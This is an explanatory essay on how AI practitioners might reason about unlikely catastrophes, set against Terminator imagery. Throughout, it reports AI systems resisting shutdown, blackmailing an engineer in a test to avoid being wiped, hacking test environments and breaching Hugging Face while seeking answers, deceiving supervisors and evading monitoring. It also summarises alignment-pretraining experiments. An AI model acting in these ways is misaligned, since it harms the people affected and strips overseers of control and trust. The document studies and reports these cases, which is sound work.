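# How people working on AI should reason about unlikely catastrophes they cannot influence

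## What does the film image of a machine takeover share with present concerns about AI?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one, and practitioners, the people who build, study, deploy or regulate AI systems, often have to say what they think of this idea. A practitioner may well think such a catastrophe is unlikely and that nothing in their own work would change its likelihood. Deciding how to respond is then a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It is also a problem about evidence, since the practitioner could be wrong about the likelihood or about their own influence.

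The public's picture of the danger of a machine takeover comes from films. A real security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 got its nickname from one of them.

### The Terminator and older stories

*James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) retells the plot of the *Terminator* films, which Cameron began in 1984. The American military hands its strategic defence to a computer network called Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet, which sees humanity as a threat, attacks Russia to provoke a nuclear counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. It later sends cyborgs that look like people back through time to kill members of the human resistance.

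Earlier stories had similar plots. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew after reading the lips of astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it. In Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a computer called AM hates humans and torments the last few survivors. The underlying question is what happens if the creation breaks out, which Kellman and Bahr trace to *Frankenstein*. They also repeat the legend that Cameron got his idea from a fever dream, which is some reason not to treat the film as a forecast.

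### How people could lose control of AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised this concern well before Skynet appeared on film, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The present concern has four steps.

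To escape control, a system would have to plan and act over long periods, deceive the people supervising it, evade monitoring, and perhaps copy itself to other machines. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of these abilities, mostly in laboratory settings, but judged them too weak to enable loss of control.

The next step is misalignment, which is when an AI has a goal that differs from the one its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into code, and the reward can favor outputs they did not want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin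 that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

Then people give the system autonomy. Its potential for harm depends on what they connect it to and what they allow it to do. A customer service chatbot has few ways to cause harm, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing could set up more computing resources for itself. Companies have commercial reasons to grant such access early and to spend less on safeguards.

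In the last step, nobody corrects the system in time. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and some find shortcuts that score well without doing what the testers wanted, so a fault can stay hidden until the model is in use. A system with a misaligned goal might also resist shutdown, even with no wish to live, because it cannot finish its task while it is off. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency of different goals to favour the same means instrumental convergence.

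### Point by point

The way people hand control to the machine in the films is close to the present concern about AI. Congress funds Skynet, the military switches it on, and people take themselves out of decisions about the missiles. Researchers who worry about loss of control likewise expect people to give AI systems access and permissions. In both cases, the system then works against the people who started it, and they try to correct it too late.

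The films and present concerns differ over consciousness. The plot of the films depends on the moment Skynet becomes self-aware, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about whether the system experiences anything. The report's list includes "situational awareness", but the term covers only a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, for instance that it is being tested.

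Hatred is a less simple case, because it features more in how people remember the *Terminator* films than in the scripts. An Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous writer skluug cites the dialogue, in which Skynet sees all people as a threat in the first film and fights back in the second when its operators try to shut it down. This is an example of instrumental convergence. But AM and the machine antagonist of *The Matrix* do hate humans.

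Present concerns about AI depend little on robot bodies. A system that can run code, open accounts, move money or write persuasively can affect the world without a body.

Researchers disagree about whether a takeover would be as sudden as the film's single day of revolt. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an overt takeover by a very capable system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Researchers still take the possibility of a sudden takeover seriously, so the film's timing is better described as one version of the concern than as a mistake.

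### One concern among several

Takeover is one of several worries about AI, and for many people it is not the main one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Chinese companies and several foreign universities contributed, sorts the risks into five groups. Criminal misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm. Slower effects on society, including on jobs and education, are building up. The fifth group is catastrophic and existential risks, and according to the paper, the conditions that might trigger a disaster are still poorly understood.

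Among present concerns about AI, its effect on jobs has the most data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, though others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Bias is an older concern. A system that screens job applicants or loan requests can treat groups of people unequally because its training data reflects unequal treatment. Concentration of power has recently become a more prominent concern. In TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worries that a few powerful companies dominate the development of AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears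 people who use AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears AI killing everyone.

People often invoke the film when they raise these other concerns. Israel's military has used a system called Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, and Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who took this to mean that Skynet had arrived. The military says that analysts examine each target independently. Whether or not that is true, Lavender is a case of people using a machine against other people. The same objections would apply to a system that did exactly what its commanders wanted, so better methods for keeping AI under its operators' control would not answer them.

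### The dispute over the comparison

Many of those who worry most about AI reject the comparison with *The Terminator*, and skluug has collected examples. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories of robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture such robots find the whole subject ridiculous. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, called the Hollywood scenario a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about catastrophic risk from AI, complained to Harris about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

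Unlike advocates who deny the likeness, skluug argues that the films and the concern rest on the same two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Time travel is irrelevant, because nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about that. skluug also accuses these advocates of dishonesty, suspecting that they deny the likeness because the film sounds silly. They then describe something that sounds just like it, which leaves listeners wondering what they have misunderstood.

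One reply to the post came from a researcher who had helped run a survey on this point. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 responded. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or "other", was the explanation.

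| Scenario | Median probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A single system quickly becomes very powerful and takes over | 10% |
| AI systems that seek influence end up seizing control | 12% |
| Disaster builds slowly while AI systems do their assigned jobs very well | 12.5% |
| People misuse AI | 10% |
| AI worsens a war between humans | 10% |
| Other | 20% |

According to the reply, only the first two resemble the films, so skluug had no ground for presenting such scenarios as the view of the field. (Medians, unlike one person's answers, need not add up to 100%.) Individual opinions were stronger than the even spread suggests. In the fuller results of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less. The median respondent put 50% on the first three scenarios together,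 so misaligned systems taking control of the future remained a leading worry, though in a broader form than the films show.

These figures deserve only modest weight because the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, the respondents reported low confidence in their answers, and they answered six years ago, when AI systems could do far less. Still, the figures support the reply's amended claim that AI risk *could* be like *The Terminator*, and skluug admitted being wrong about the field.

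Other critics reject the comparison for the opposite reason, because they want to dismiss the concern along with the image. Steven Greenhut did so in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. A company may have a commercial reason to tell that story, since calling its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But that motive does not settle whether the story is true, and Turing, Good and Wiener raised such concerns without having AI products to sell.

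### Skynet Day

OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July 2026, and the next day is nicknamed "Skynet Day".

The label fit much of what happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, said in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that no human was in the loop, that nobody intended the attack, and that it did real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, added that until recently people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction. Forkast reported that Altman called it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for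 the test, which parallels the handover in the film.

The film image of a machine takeover got the motive wrong. The models were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Skynet's operators could not shut it down, but Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that OpenAI was still able to shut down the models. He also said that the models set no goals of their own and could not sustain themselves.

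The label also suggests a single moment, like the film's 2:14 a.m., when in fact people had weeks in which they could have stepped in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, from OpenAI's own technical report, that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is an ordinary kind of misalignment, where the reward doesn't match the intended goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

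Whether the July 2026 incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes this incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition. Apollo Research found that definitions also vary across the literature and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Since OpenAI could stop its models, the incident was at most a partial loss of control, and it showed all four steps on a small scale.

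### Three practitioners and three terms

Suppose three people are reading the news on Skynet Day, and friends ask each of them whether the machines are about to take over. All three have work to do that afternoon. An engineer at a hospital software firm is adding a purchased AI model to a program that drafts medication lists. A safety researcher at a leading AI company tests unreleased models and can ask colleagues to halt a test. A government official is drafting rules on how AI companies must report incidents.

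Their answers to the friends will express a credence, which is how likely a person thinks something is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The informal name for a credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is p(doom), though people define the catastrophe differently and set different time limits. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, or 0.1 on this scale.

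What they do that afternoon depends on more than credence. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 0.02 chance that the new program contains a fault, and that the fault would give 50 patients a wrong dose. The expected harm is 0.02 × 50, or one patient. Two days of extra checks would cut the chance to 0.005 and the expected harm to a quarter of a patient. The engineer can then weigh the expected reduction of three quarters of a patient against the two days' delay.

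Influence is the amount by which a person's act changes the probability or severity of an outcome. The engineer's checks change the probability of the dosing fault by 0.015. The same engineer might also have a credence of 0.02 in an AI catastrophe but see nothing in the medication program that would change that number. The safety researcher is in a different position, as the June alert at OpenAI suggests, because a person with the authority to halt that evaluation could have prevented the breach. The official may instead influence severity. A duty to report within days might not change the chance of the next escape, but it might still give the affected company time to secure its systems.

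## Does the film image change what people worry about and work on?

Most people have seen the film image of AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

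Critics say the image does harm because it draws worry and work away from real dangers and towards an imaginary one. That could happen only if films made people worry more about a takeover, the extra worry displaced other worries, and money and work shifted as a result. The evidence differs for each step.

### Skynet as a "charismatic" threat

Agar and Vilaça (2025) set out the criticism most fully in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They accept that superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people in every respect, is possible and perhaps imminent. But many terrible things are possible, including an alien battle fleet arriving in 2030, and people rightly spend little time worrying about most of them. Agar and Vilaça suspect that films have led people to worry about superintelligence more than it warrants.

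Agar and Vilaça begin with charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber described as a quality that leads people to treat someone as set apart and having exceptional powers. They extend the idea from people to threats. Conservationists know a similar problem because the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Skynet is like the tiger, and climate change is like the mole-rat because people in rich countries experience it mostly as bad weather, while the worst harm falls on the poor.

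In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, Elke Weber (2010) suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one risk they worry less about others. If so, worrying more about Skynet means worrying less about something else. Agar and Vilaça apply this to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals. A scientist who is close to a better cancer treatment may reasonably ignore climate change, as long as enough other people worry about it.

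Finally, they distinguish two causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate damage is speeding up. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series where a mutated fungus nearly wipes out humanity. The series gives people no reason to worry more about fungi, though a sound paper documenting infections in mice would. Agar and Vilaça think the arrival of ChatGPT was an intrinsic cause for a bit more worry about superintelligence, and that some of the remaining increase comes from Skynet. They fear that climate change gets less attention as a result, as do duller consequences of AI such as displaced workers and the electricity that training consumes.

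Agar and Vilaça say that they do not estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. Without some idea of the right amount, nobody can show that it takes up too large a share of people's worry. An extrinsic cause, such as a film, might raise worry from far too little to nearly enough. They accept that this can happen. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) made people take climate change more seriously, although climate scientists do not seriously consider its sudden ice age. Their argument is therefore a reason to ask where a worry came from, but it cannot show that people worry too much about AI.

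The intrinsic case has also changed since they wrote. In March 2025 they could point out that a system like Skynet would be a radical departure from language models trained on web text, which was unlikely to contain nuclear launch codes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have launch codes, but the break-in, unlike the nickname "Skynet Day", was new evidence about what such models can do.

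### Is the pool of worry really finite?

The best-known support for the finite pool is an experiment with Argentine farmers, which Elke Weber describes. The farmers considered two versions of the same planting decision, one of which included a forecast of bad weather. For each version, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about the political situation, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices at harvest. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

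COVID-19 allowed a much larger test. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Elke Weber and colleagues tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China as the pandemic spread. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and 17.6 million tweets. It reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 grew tended to worry more about climate change too. Psychologists call this spillover "affect generalization".

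*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. It also found little evidence that the pandemic had reduced their concern about the climate. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Some evidence does suggest that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million posts and found less fear and anxiety in tweets about climate change when COVID-19 surged, especially in 2020. But the mix of people who post about a subject can change from week to week, so a panel that questions the same people twice is better evidence about worry.

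Attention therefore looks more like a finite pool than worry does, and the sentence that Agar and Vilaça quote from Weber to explain the pool is about attention. Their argument could still work if it were about attention instead of worry. For practitioners, attention also matters more, because an afternoon spent on one problem is not available for another. But this change to the argument does not show where the attention would otherwise have gone, since someone who reads about Skynet for an hour might have spent that hour on football.

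Worry may also lead to less work than expected. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a risk, feel better, and stop. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming tended to change their farming methods, protect their prices, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. A practitioner who signs an open letter about AI and then returns to other work might be showing the same bias.

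### Why a vivid story can mislead in both directions

One well-known bias, the availability heuristic, helps explain how a film could change someone's credence without providing evidence. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a film supplies a memorable example of an event that has never happened. Similarly, one scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

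The other bias is the conjunction fallacy. A story with more details can seem likelier than a vaguer one, although added detail can only lower its probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

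With *The Terminator*, the fallacy can lead people to worry too little as well as too much. Suppose a practitioner puts the probability that people will one day lose control of a powerful AI system at 0.1, the probability that such a system would be a military one at 0.2, and the probability that a military system out of control would start a nuclear war at 0.1. The film's scenario then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.002. Someone who finds the film convincing may give its scenario a much higher probability, while someone who finds it absurd may dismiss loss of control altogether, even though the film's scenario accounts for only 0.002 of the 0.1.

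Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think this second mistake is a real danger. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they say films help audiences imagine a loss of control but may leave them thinking it belongs with superhero villains and not in policy debates.

### Experiments on films and headlines

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, two political scientists, tested the effect of films on opinion and described the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Some questions called the weapons "killer robots". Half the sample first said which science-fiction films and series they had seen, then gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half gave their opinion first.

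Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The films may not explain this, since people who choose to watch many of them may differ in other ways. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. But the experiment could not measure how decades of exposure had already affected everyone, and a reminder of *The Terminator* may have little effect on people who know it well.

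Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate harms, using news headlines instead of films. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

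Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or become capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant how likely the outcome was in the next ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it occurred. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. The P values are corrected for the number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

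| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
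| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it. In every group of the third study, people rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as much more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

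The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The drop did not recur in the third study, whose figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. That result is consistent with a small drop, but not with one of 0.42.

These results count against the idea that fear of doom crowds out other fears about AI in people's minds. They are weaker evidence about Agar and Vilaça's main worry, which concerns climate change, and no evidence about the effect of hearing the same story for years. Questionnaire ratings also can't show what a foundation funds, what a laboratory's staff work on, or which bills a legislature passes. Even if voters care about several problems at once, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose among them.

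Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. If Skynet were as charismatic as Agar and Vilaça suppose, one would expect these messages to do better, so the image may be famous without moving people to do anything.

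Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so they were looking for messages that work. They also wrote the messages themselves, with only three per theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist worsened the result for the whole mental health theme, and poor wording could have done the same for existential risk. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so a person may find a message about jobs more compelling and still be worried about extinction.

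### Where attention and money went

Public attention has followed real events at least as much as stories about extinction. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after leading scientists and company heads signed a widely reported statement on extinction risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

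Money is harder to trace, but the most easily compared grants do not suggest that worry about extinction displaced other concerns. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what the group would have received without the talk of extinction, but its support did not suddenly collapse.

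Governments' agendas are mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. A few days later the British government held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four discussions of risk related to existential risk. The government argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with the other harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies act, but it also shows that an agenda can narrow without any change in what people worry about.

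Despite this evidence, people still complain that talk of AI doomsday is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to such talk. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The survey experiments cannot settle her argument, which is about who sets the agenda, because powerful people can steer a debate without changing what most people fear.

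By the time she wrote, many Americans did fear catastrophe. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) described a Politico poll with a similar result and linked it to warnings from AI leaders. These polls do not prove a large rise in worry, since Trippenbach and colleagues had found that about 60% of respondents in several earlier polls were concerned about loss of control, and the questions differ.

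Any rise in worry in 2026 would have causes other than films. The Hugging Face incident took place in July, and ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of "serious" risks just before the Express Tribune published its story. Whether such a warning is an intrinsic cause of worry depends on what the speaker knows. A company head who has seen unpublished test results may be passing on evidence, but a warning made to promote a product is closer to advertising.

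Specialists are worried too. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Many of them have surely seen *The Terminator*, but they also work with the technology and so have better access to the evidence. However, the survey covers what they want others to do, which may be quite different from what they work on themselves.

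### Did asteroid films help?

Asteroid defence is the usual example of a film image doing some good. skluug quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, calling its political success in the United States a "real success story". In his account, a comet struck Jupiter and made the news. Two films about objects threatening Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, then came out around the time that efforts to find dangerous asteroids gained the support of both parties.

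The order of events makes it hard to credit the films with much of this support. The comet hit Jupiter in 1994, four years before either film, and was a reason to worry in itself because it showed that a large impact on a planet could happen within a human lifetime. Congress had taken an interest even earlier, and NASA produced a plan for an asteroid survey at its request in 1992. The films may have made it easier to keep the subject alive and fund the work, but Ord says only that they coincided with the support, and we can't test what would have happened without them.

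Asteroids also had advantages that AI lacks. Astronomers could count them, calculate their orbits and estimate roughly what a survey would cost, and no large industry stood to lose from the search. Ord is not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, similarly influenced opinion and policy. Its audience already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many older viewers remembered bombed cities. In both cases people already had evidence of the risk, and those persuaded by the image had a policy they could support.

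### A test for one's own list

In a book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre asked whether people would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes his question in an article on the film's influence. Practitioners can likewise ask whether each risk they prioritise would stay on their list if no film had shown it.

It helps to write down the evidence for a worry and cross out everything that comes from fiction, including headlines that merely repeat the film image. If the safety researcher from the previous section listed "models that get past our monitoring," that worry would stay, because the Hugging Face incident is evidence for it. "The day a model becomes self-aware and turns on us" would lose nearly all its support, because the self-awareness comes from the films.

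The hospital engineer may have written "the AI takes over the hospital". Without the film image, there is little reason to worry about this, since the model only drafts medication lists. A narrower concern remains, that the program may have access to records or systems it does not need, and the engineer can check this in an afternoon.

An item may fail the test only because nobody has studied the danger, in which case it makes sense to spend a little time looking for evidence. An item that passes is not necessarily urgent, because the test does not measure probability or influence. The test also cannot identify dangers missing from the list, which is the problem that most concerns Agar and Vilaça. They compare it to pricing holiday insurance, where an insurer has to consider lost luggage, bad weather and illness as well as kidnapping by terrorists. The government official could look for missing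 dangers by asking hospitals, banks and small software firms what has gone wrong with AI in the past year. The official might learn, for example, that small firms have nobody who can investigate an incident, so a duty to report within days would produce very few useful reports.

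## Do stories about hostile AI change how AI systems behave?

Companies train AI models on text that includes science fiction about machines that attack people, as well as news and research about how AI might go wrong. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this text may make the models behave worse. If so, the film image of hostile AI could do harm even if it didn't affect what people fear.

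### How a model learns what an AI does

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web. To predict well, it has to learn how different characters speak and act, including doctors, angry forum users and ships' computers. In post-training, its developer trains it to respond as a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory in which pretraining teaches the model many characters, or personas, and post-training draws out and refines one of them.

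A language model plays the role of an AI assistant, so the text about AIs in its training data may affect how it behaves in that role. In a harmless example from Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

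Post-training cannot cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one a model may fall back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that the real examples of AI behavior on the web mostly show well-behaved chatbots, while experts tend to write about how AIs fail. A model entering post-training might therefore treat the assistant as an honest character, or as a hostile one that pretends to be honest. Both characters would give the same answers during training, so the training could not correct a model that had assumed the hostile one.

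By 2025 there were signs that writing about hostile AI was changing how models behaved. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 had sometimes taken on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts from the company's published research on deception. Turner also noticed that much of the misbehaviour in real models closely matched what people had predicted online. But the predictions may have been right, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for. Testing Turner's explanation against these required an experiment that changed the training text and kept everything else the same.

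### Four models trained on different text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated forms such as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

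The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help with many different goals. Each question appeared in eight formats, half with the answers in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first answer would not distort the score.

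Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions. The team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
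|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seemed to make the model worse, since removing it lowered both scores. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including much that was unrelated to villains, so we cannot tell from this result which kind of text was responsible.

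Adding more text about misaligned AI raised the score by only six points on the situations that the text covered and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so even the worst of the four models had no general preference for the misaligned action. The web may already contain so much text about misbehaving AIs that adding a little more makes little difference.

Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. This text also worked better than filtering. Tice and colleagues note that in many of these documents the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such choices.

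All four models then went through the same post-training. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained with added aligned text 9%, so the benefit of the aligned text shrank from 36 points to 25. Unlike this benefit, the harm from the misaligned text did not last, and the model trained on more of it now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when the team added the misaligned documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

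The experiment has important limits. The team trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The models were also far weaker than the ones companies now sell, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a plan.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in a test

Anthropic studied a similar effect in its own models. In 2025 it had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose him.

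Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had rewarded such conduct by accident.
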